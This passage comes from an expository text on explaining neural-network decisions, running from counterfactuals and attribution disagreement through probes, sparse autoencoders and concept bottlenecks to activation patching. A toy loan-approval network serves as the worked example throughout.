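A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing up credit. It describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000, who would have received one on £45,000. They find such statements by searching for an input x′ that minimises

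λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that differ from the desired output y′, and d measures the distance from the original input x. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Mathematically this resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

In the applicant's case, the output is the decision, and each changed answer counts as a distance of 1. The search finds two nearest approved applications, (1,1,1) and (1,0,0). Either lower debt or a shorter residence alone would have brought approval. These two explanations correspond to the comparisons with her sister and her neighbour. Neither includes her income, which affects her score but not the decision.

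The distance measure breaks such ties and can change the answer in other ways. Wachter and colleagues trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the search using ordinary squared distance changed her race to white, her grade average to 5.3 and her exam score to 28.9. (For another student, it gave a grade average of 8.4.) Exam scores have a much wider range than grade averages, so a change of a few exam points counted as a long distance. When the researchers scaled each input by its typical variation and used absolute differences, the student's grade average stayed the same and her exam score rose to 33.5, but her race still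 changed to white.

This change showed that the network's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have shown that the prediction did not depend on race, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs that a decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals.

The nearest input can also be useless as an explanation. Barely visible changes to a photograph can make a network assign it to a different class. Wachter and colleagues point out that such an altered photograph is a counterfactual "by a different name". It is close to the original but probably outside the range of real photographs, so it doesn't show how a real photograph would have had to differ to be classified differently.

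### Why the answers differ

The loan network's attributions for the same refusal are:

| Method and comparison | Income | Debt | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one entry from her form | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Adding one entry to a blank form | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| LIME, weight halved for each deletion | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley, blank form | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shapley, average of all eight applicants | 0 | −1.25 | −0.625 |
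| Integrated gradients, from (0,1,0) | +1 | −3 | −1 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the rows measure different things. The deletion row shows what would happen if someone withdrew one entry. The Shapley rows divide a total difference among the inputs, so they mix the effect of income on short-term residents with its effect on long-term residents, even though only one of these effects applies to any given person.

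Most of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from interactions between inputs. Among applicants with low debt, the loan network's score is exactly 3 + a − c, so the inputs don't interact. If the baseline also has low debt, deletion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all agree that a steady income adds 1 point and a long residence subtracts 1. *GRANITE* (2026) generalises this idea by tracing disagreement between explanations to how they fill in absent inputs and how they count interactions, then searching for regions of the input space where the explanations agree. In the loan network, such a search would find agreement for everyone except applicants with high debt, for whom a single number per input isn't enough.

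Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report these with a ten-item checklist. They argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually makes little sense, because each follows from its own assumptions. This seems right for methods that calculate what they are meant to, but a method can also produce scores that have little to do with the network.

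### Maps that survive random weights

An attribution for an image is usually a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels are supposed to be the ones that mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. Once all the layers were random, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed completely.

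Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps of the plain gradient and those from GradCAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer. It hardly changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost at once, but someone judging the map by eye would have missed this.

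In a separate test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but learned nothing that carried over to new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised its shape.

Later results narrow the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that maps from methods which leave the gradients unmodified change when the network's weights are randomized. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. In its experiments, each picture contained two objects, and the networks were trained to label one of them. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those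 of a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a map that merely outlines the object is hard to distinguish from one that explains the label.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image network and found that the maps did change substantially when the weights were random. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it correctly describes how the network uses them.

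### Disagreement in practice

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal for which one method showed a bankruptcy pushing the decision towards refusal and another showed it pushing towards approval.

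The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the plain gradient had a correlation of only 0.001 over individual pixels.

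Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses about how they settle such conflicts, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A user who picks a favourite method may get an explanation that doesn't answer their question.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes reducing disagreement between explanation methods by adding their agreement to the model's training objective. This could make explanations of the new model more consistent, but it can't show which explanation of the old model was right, and the methods can agree on a misleading explanation.

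Attributions also depend on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons, over 24 datasets, between pairs of models that made the same predictions. Both SHAP and LIME gave systematically different attributions for tree-based and linear models. The two loan networks show the same effect. The one with a separate unit for low debt makes the same eight decisions as the other, but against the blank form its Shapley values for the applicant are +1 for income and −1 for residence. The difference disappears if one attributes the decision instead of the score, so here the attributions reflect a real difference between the networks' scores and are a problem only for someone who reads them as facts about borrowers.

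*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two inputs are strongly correlated, a ranking that orders every pair of inputs cannot be both faithful to each model and stable under retraining. Equally good models can rely on either input, and retraining may switch which one the model uses. Avoiding this conflict requires leaving some pairs unordered, for example by averaging over many models and treating the correlated inputs as tied. For a lender that retrains its network every month, a tie may well be the honest answer, although it gives less information about the network that made this month's decision.

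### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that, for a large family of methods, one cannot safely infer from a positive attribution that more of the input would raise the output, or from an attribution of 0 that the input makes no difference. People often make both inferences. The paper cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that entry criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

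The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear here if it treats each input separately whenever the model just adds up the inputs' separate effects. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and the score is 0 at £0 and 5 at £50,000. With £0 as the baseline, completeness requires an attribution of +5 for an applicant who earns £50,000. The attribution is the same whether the score is still rising at £50,000 or peaked earlier and is now falling, so she can't tell from it whether earning slightly more would help.

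Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs. They consider a user who has to decide between two hypotheses about how a model behaves near a given input, for example that its output rises or that it falls, and who sees only the attribution. They prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the chances of a correct verdict under each hypothesis, for whichever model makes that verdict least likely. A coin flip does equally well. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and bends the function further away until the attribution takes any desired value.

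That argument assumes that the input can vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. It also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to bend there, as neural networks are. The theorem does not hold for linear models, where most methods give the right answer. It also doesn't cover the loan network, whose inputs take only two values, but the same false inferences appear there. Income has a Shapley value of +0.5 against the blank form, yet adding a steady income to (0,0,1) lowers the score from 1 to 0.

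A worst-case theorem may not describe how real networks behave, since training might never produce such awkward functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, probably because both predictions concern small changes near the input. No method did much better than chance on images.

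They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. One of their examples uses a model whose output can't change too abruptly. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether small changes to ten pixels affect its output, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. For the loan network, eight runs answer every question of this kind. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a user has to know what to ask.

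### Which inputs mattered, and why

A careful lender could tell the applicant, "Your long residence lowered your score by 2 points compared with an otherwise identical applicant who moved in recently, and you lost the loan as a result." This explanation names an input, states the comparison and is easy to check. The Shapley version would be that her residence lowered her score by half a point relative to a blank form, averaged over the orders of filling it in. That is also true, but it is hard to see how she could use it.

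Neither statement explains why a long residence should count against anyone with her income and debt. If the explanation depends on facts outside the inputs, such as the intensive care in the pneumonia study, an attribution can't supply it.

Attributions to inputs also omit what happens inside the network, partly by design. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however different their hidden units are. This requirement is sensible if the aim is to assign credit to inputs, but it means that integrated gradients can't show whether a network has a unit for low debt.

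The omission matters most when the inputs are not things people would give as reasons. A loan form has entries like income and debt, but a photograph has only pixels, and a map of the important pixels leaves the viewer to guess what about them mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Switching patches on and off could not explain that label, because the sepia tone is in all of them. An explanation would have to mention the tone, which would require finding out whether the model represents it.

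## Finding human concepts in the latent space

Browne and Swift argue that explaining a deep network requires working out what its hidden layers represent. They cite a study in which changing one pixel was enough, in most cases, to make an image network give a wrong label, but a person learns nothing useful from a counterfactual about one pixel. A better explanation of why a network labels a photograph as a bird might mention the beak, but it would be faithful only if the network represented beaks in some form.

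### Why single neurons seldom match single concepts

Human concepts would be easiest to find if each neuron (another name for a hidden unit) represented one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Real image networks have some neurons like this, but they seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, like the unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

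A network can represent concepts in a distributed code, where each concept corresponds to a pattern of values across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Geometrically, such a pattern is a direction in the latent space. For example, language models encode words as lists of numbers called word embeddings. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". Gender therefore seems to correspond to a direction, which need not align with any single coordinate.

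In some layers, single coordinates have no special status. An engineer could rotate the axes of a word embedding and change the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The network's outputs would stay the same, but every coordinate would now mix several of the old ones. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately, so features are more likely to line up with neurons in a layer that has ReLUs. Elhage and colleagues suggest that features often still don't line up because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

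Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network needs to store three features, each either absent (0) or present (1). Elhage and colleagues studied small networks of this kind, which compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then try to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

One arrangement places the three features at 120 degrees to each other, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If b is 0, the network reads a feature back by multiplying h by that feature's direction, one coordinate at a time, and adding the products. The ReLU then sets any negative result to 0.

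| Features present | h | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network restores any feature perfectly when it is the only one present. When two are present, it restores each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out and the output is the same as if there were none. Both neurons are polysemantic. The first has the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for either of the others, a combination people have no word for. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a measure of crowding that divides the sum of the squared weights in W by the number of neurons. Here it gives 1.5 features per neuron.

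The network could instead give two features a neuron each and drop the third. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, dropping one gives an average squared error of p. The triangle's average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³, which is lower when p is below about 0.46. At p = 0.01 it is about 66 times lower, because two features are almost never present at once. Training only to reduce this error will therefore tend to produce overlapping directions when features are rare.

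Elhage and colleagues found this pattern when they trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate range where directions overlap and the network still drops some features. Larger layers have room for many more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from their toy models to real networks. If it does, someone who examines neurons one at a time is looking at mixtures of features.

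### Probes

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for its direction with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations (the values in a hidden layer for a given input). They collect inputs with and without the concept, record the activations z for each, and fit weights v so that v·z is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The probe's accuracy on new inputs shows how well the concept can be read from that layer.

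The loan network has no unit for low debt, but a probe would still detect low debt from h1 and h2. Among the eight possible applicants, h1 + h2 is exactly 2 for everyone with low debt and at most 1 for everyone else, so a probe with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 1.5 classifies all eight correctly.

No probe can do the same for long residence, even though it made the difference between refusal and approval for the refused applicant, (1,0,1). She shares her latent representation with (0,0,0), who has a short residence, so a probe must give them both the same answer and get one of them wrong.

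Probes have found familiar concepts in much larger systems. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many strong correspondences between the program's representations and human chess concepts emerged during training.

Superposition limits what a probe can read, because probes are usually linear, meaning they only multiply and add. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. A narrower layer might therefore contain a concept that overlaps too much with others for a linear probe to read reliably.

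In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), Been Kim and colleagues proposed a variant that also tests how a concept affects the network's output. They fit a probe to separate, say, pictures of stripes from random pictures, and call the direction it finds a concept activation vector. They then calculate the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's "zebra" score. In the loan network, a step in the low-debt direction raises every applicant's score.

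### Readable concepts and used concepts

Suppose an engineer adds a third hidden unit, h3 = c, to the loan network but gives it a weight of 0 in the score. A probe can read long residence perfectly from h3, but changing h3 never changes a decision. Residence still affects decisions through h1 and h2, so someone who relied on the probe would be right that residence matters but would wrongly think it acts through h3.

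Browne and Swift suggest that whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with whiskers. By that standard, h3 means long residence. The standard seems reasonable for deciding what a unit means, but explaining a decision also requires showing that the decision depended on the unit.

The low-debt direction passes this further test. If the engineer intervenes inside the network by changing the refused applicant's latent values from (0,0) to (1,1), her score rises from 0 to 3. Her sister, who differs from her only in having low debt, also scores 3.

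Interventions are harder when directions overlap. In the three-feature example, moving h one step in the direction of feature 1 also lowers the readings for features 2 and 3 by half a step each. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) raise the same problem for probes in general. They write that even with an accurate probe, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only the one concept changes. They regard an accurate probe as necessary but not sufficient for explaining a network in terms of a concept.

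### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find concepts that someone has thought of and collected examples for. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It is a separate small network that a researcher trains on the activations z of the network under study:

f = ReLU(Wₑz + bₑ)

ẑ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The list f has many more entries than z, and each entry has its own direction, a column of W_d. These columns form a dictionary. The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding z. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from only a few dictionary entries. The columns usually have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

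The three-feature example shows why this might work. If one feature is present at a time, a dictionary with the three true directions rebuilds each point from one entry at strength 1. A dictionary with the directions up, down, left and right also rebuilds every point exactly, but it needs 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up" for feature 2. That total of 1.37 is larger than 1, so the penalty favours the true directions.

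The loss has no term that rewards meaningful entries, though. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the true directions need a total strength of 2, but a dictionary with an extra entry for the pair needs only 1. If the two features often occur together, the autoencoder may learn the combination instead of the separate features, like an English dictionary that lists "salt and pepper" but not "salt".

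*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The method doesn't name the features, so a person or a language model reads the passages that activate each one most strongly and proposes a description, such as "legal text". To check a description, researchers often give it to a separate language model, along with new passages, and ask the model to predict which ones activate the feature. The score measures how well the description matches when the feature is active, but not whether the network uses the feature.

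Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether such scores even depend on what the autoencoder has learned. They built three baselines in which either the directions or the pattern of activity was constrained to random values, much as Adebayo and colleagues had randomized weights to test saliency maps. The baselines did about as well as fully trained autoencoders:

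| Test | Random baseline | Trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing outputs by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Other results point the same way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) summarises several of them:

- Paulo and Belrose trained the same autoencoder repeatedly from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of the features were shared between runs.
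- Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), found that probes built on autoencoder features did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations, including when data were scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test data differed from the training data.
- Wu and colleagues found that adjusting autoencoder features was a worse way to steer a model's output than prompting it, or than adding the average difference between activations with and without a concept.

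Defenders of sparse autoencoders can answer some of these criticisms. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the tests are insufficient to certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. A test that a random dictionary can pass is too easy, but the trained dictionary may still be better in ways the test doesn't measure. The comparison with logistic regression also uses concepts that people have already labelled, for which a probe is the obvious tool, while autoencoders are meant to find concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

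The 30% figure is more troubling because it bears on that use. If a surprising feature turns up in one run and not the next, it may be a product of the autoencoder rather than part of the network. But a large network might also contain far more real directions than one dictionary can hold, so that each run finds a different selection. Low overlap is consistent with both explanations. For now, a labelled feature looks like a hypothesis about the network that someone has to confirm by intervening on the network.

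### Concept bottlenecks

Instead of searching for concepts after training, an engineer can require the network to use them. A concept bottleneck model has two stages:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first stage, g, estimates a list of named concepts from the input x. The second, f, calculates the decision from those estimates alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the decision is a grade for the severity of arthritis. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the stages:

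- An independent bottleneck trains each stage separately, and f learns from the true concept labels.
- A sequential bottleneck trains g first, and f then learns from g's estimates.
- A joint bottleneck trains both stages at once to minimise the error in the decision plus λ times the error in the concepts.

They tested these models on 36,369 examples from a study of knee arthritis, with 10 concepts that radiologists had graded, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray errors below are root mean squared errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

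| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. It also represented the concepts better than the standard networks did. On the X-rays, its concept estimates had an average correlation of 0.84 with the radiologists' grades, compared with 0.72 for the best probe of a standard network. A user can correct the estimates. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten X-ray concepts with their true values, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

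The user can also get a counterfactual explanation in medical terms. If changing the estimate for joint space lowers the grade, the user can say that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis without the narrow joint space. This explains the model's prediction, not what causes arthritis. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might help a model predict arthritis even though making a knee swell would not cause the disease.

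In a bottleneck, the decision depends on the input only through the concept values, so the network certainly uses them. But the values may not mean what their names suggest. Suppose a lender builds a bottleneck with a single concept, low debt, scored between 0 and 1, where 0.5 or more counts as low. The first stage gives 0.9 to everyone with low debt. It gives 0.4 to people with high debt, a steady income and a short residence, and 0.1 to everyone else. Rounded to yes or no, these scores are always right about debt. The second stage approves anyone with at least 0.3, which includes the people with high debt who scored 0.4.

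This model makes the same eight decisions as the original loan network. The refused applicant gets a "low debt" value of 0.1, while her neighbour, who has the same debt, gets 0.4 and receives the loan. The values differ because information about income and residence has leaked through the variable. The lender might therefore mislead the applicant by telling her that the system considers only debt. Rounding the values before passing them on would stop the leak, but the neighbour would then be refused too.

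*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares ordinary bottlenecks with "minimal" ones. An ordinary bottleneck is trained so that each concept can be predicted from its internal values, but those values can also contain other information. A minimal bottleneck is also trained so that each value can be predicted from its concept. The lender's model would fail this requirement, because "high debt" alone doesn't determine whether the value should be 0.4 or 0.1.

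Koh and colleagues saw a related problem in a joint X-ray model trained with a small λ, which gave accurate grades much more weight than accurate concepts. Its concept values matched the true ones less well, and correcting them made the grades slightly worse. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced concept values back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. The tracing used attribution methods, which can themselves mislead, but the labels in the bird experiment would allow this problem. If most crows in the data had black wings, Koh and colleagues labelled every crow as having black wings. A network could therefore learn to recognise crows and infer the wings from the species, although its explanation would suggest that it inferred the species from the wings.

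Hand-labelled concepts are also expensive. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) notes that many newer bottlenecks avoid them by using models trained to match images with text, most often CLIP. A designer can then specify a concept in words, but the meaning of each value depends on a second network, which someone also has to check.

### Concepts without a word

Elhage and colleagues avoid defining a feature as something people understand. They point out that if AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, found an important chemical structure, people might not understand it at first. A bottleneck built from known concepts would leave out such a feature, and researchers could not use a probe to look for it.

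Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts of this kind and teach them to people. AlphaZero uses a neural network together with a search that explores possible continuations of a game. The researchers took positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. For each one, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with inferior lines, and looked for the sparsest direction v that satisfied

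v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and inferior lines. (When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.) Any such v is a candidate for what distinguishes the better plan.

They then filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct v better than activations from grandmasters' games, which removed another 27.1%. A concept that passes the novelty test is less visible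 in the human games they sampled, but some player may still have had the idea.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published results are anonymous.

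| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(Schut and colleagues report the last gain as 6 points, but their fractions give 9 points.) Together, the players raised their score from 25% to 47% correct. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

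Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Some of the new puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than any particular concept. The researchers think this is less likely for such experienced players, but unlike in their test of the student network, they had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that the study covered only standard chess positions. That paper examines a different chess network, whose play falls from grandmaster strength to near amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. A concept that works in ordinary positions may not carry over to unusual ones.

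There is also some evidence that AlphaZero uses these concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, found that AlphaZero could solve more puzzles involving a concept when its activations were pushed in the direction of that concept. However, the concepts tested were strategic themes that chess players already have names for, so the result supports the method more than it supports any particular new concept.

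The method produces a vector and a set of example positions, but no description in words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then brought it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work that would otherwise have lost. After studying this line, the grandmaster wrote that the bishop move "is clever as it provokes h6".

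So the player could give a reason for that move in ordinary chess terms. It is harder to say what the move has in common with the solutions to other puzzles for the same concept. In another of these puzzles, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term and defensive goals, but warn that their description may not capture it. They add that any description in existing words will resemble existing concepts.

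One response is to invent words for concepts that people or machines lack. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes words that are precise enough to be informative but general enough to reuse. As a demonstration, it describes teaching a language model a new word that controls the length of its answers. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) also asks models what their new words mean. A model that had learned a word for incorrect answers conveyed that meaning in its description. Both examples concern concepts that people already had.

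A new word can work as a reason only if people can tell when it applies. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scores explanations of chess moves by whether the ideas they describe also hold in new positions. Current language models did poorly, often describing surface features of the board. A method that looks for properties found in one sequence of moves but not in another nearly tripled their average score. Because the method compares sequences of moves and not the engine's activations, it can give a good reason for playing a move without showing why the engine chose it.

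People also need to know why the concept counts in favour of a decision. Chess players can find out by playing on from the position and seeing who wins. If the lender coined a word for h1, say "mobility", it could truthfully tell the applicant that her mobility was too low. She could learn to calculate it from her income, debt and residence. But she still wouldn't know why it should matter to a lender, and the word might make the refusal sound better justified than it is. I expect that a new concept can become a statable reason only where someone can show what it is useful for.

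### Interpretable models from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, designers should build models that people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones, which is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Researchers often explain a deep network by training a simpler model to imitate it. Browne and Swift support Rudin's position by asking why anyone should use the network if the simpler model captures its decisions. If the simpler model doesn't capture them, its explanations are wrong for some of the people affected.

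*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial, responds to the objection that interpretable models are less accurate. It argues that it is unclear whether any high-stakes decision requires a black box, and that most people who use machine learning don't try to build an interpretable model.

The pneumonia study supports both sides. The project gave up accuracy when it chose logistic regression, but the readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted two decades later was at least as accurate as the models it was compared with. The earlier loss of accuracy was therefore partly due to the readable methods available at the time, though a hospital in the 1990s still had to choose from the models that existed.

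Koh and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. Their bottlenecks matched or beat the standard network on X-rays, where radiologists already use the named concepts to grade arthritis. On birds, even the best bottleneck made more mistakes than the standard network, though this disadvantage may be smaller than the usual test suggests. In another experiment, they pasted each species onto its own kind of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Koh and colleagues caution that a different set of concepts might not have this advantage.

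Rudin's argument seems strongest where the inputs already mean something to people, as they do in medical records and loan applications. It is weaker for photographs, where someone has to supply the concepts, and for open-ended language tasks, where no readable model performs nearly as well as the best networks. The loan network is an easy case because its policy fits in one sentence, so the lender could use the sentence itself and lose no accuracy. Someone at the lender could then have questioned the part about long residence before it was used to refuse anyone a loan.

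## Tracing the computation behind an answer

Unlike the lender's network, a large language model can't be replaced with one readable sentence, so researchers who want to know how it reaches an answer have to reconstruct the steps after training. Finding a concept in one layer is only a start, because the model may not use it.

### Swapping values between inputs

The main test is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and lets the calculation continue. If the researcher is right about what the value does, the output should change in a way they can predict.

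In the loan network, the refused applicant, (1,0,1), has the latent representation (0,0), and her neighbour, (1,0,0), has (1,0). Copying the neighbour's h1 into the applicant's run raises her score from 0 to 2, which is enough for approval. Copying h2 changes nothing, since it is 0 for both. The difference in residence therefore affects the decision only through h1. The applicant's sister, (1,1,1), has the representation (1,1). Copying the sister's h1 alone gives the applicant a score of 2, and copying h2 alone gives 1, so lower debt affects the score through both units.

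*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls these swaps interchange interventions. The network produces each copied value for some real input, whereas adding an arbitrary amount to a neuron may push it into a state that no real input produces.

### When an algorithm explains a network

Geiger and his co-authors use such interventions to define when a simple algorithm H explains a complicated system L. They need two translations. One, τ, turns states of the system into states of the algorithm, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the system into interventions on the algorithm. H is then a causal abstraction of L if

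τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, one can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and the two must agree. Matching outputs on ordinary inputs is not enough.

This condition separates the two loan networks, although they make the same eight decisions. One algorithm first computes whether the applicant has low debt (D) and whether she has both a steady income and a short residence (S), then approves her if either is true. In the second network, g1 corresponds to D and g2 to S. Giving the refused applicant her sister's g1 raises her score to 2, and so does giving her the neighbour's g2. The algorithm also approves her when given the sister's D or the neighbour's S. The network and the algorithm match on every other swap as well, so the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the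 second network.

The first network has no unit for D, but a probe can read D from the sum h1 + h2. The difference h1 − h2 is positive for exactly the people with a steady income and a short residence. A researcher could treat the sum as D and the difference as S, and swap these values between applicants. Taking the sum from one applicant and the difference from another gives 64 combinations, and the network's decision matches the algorithm's in 60 of them.

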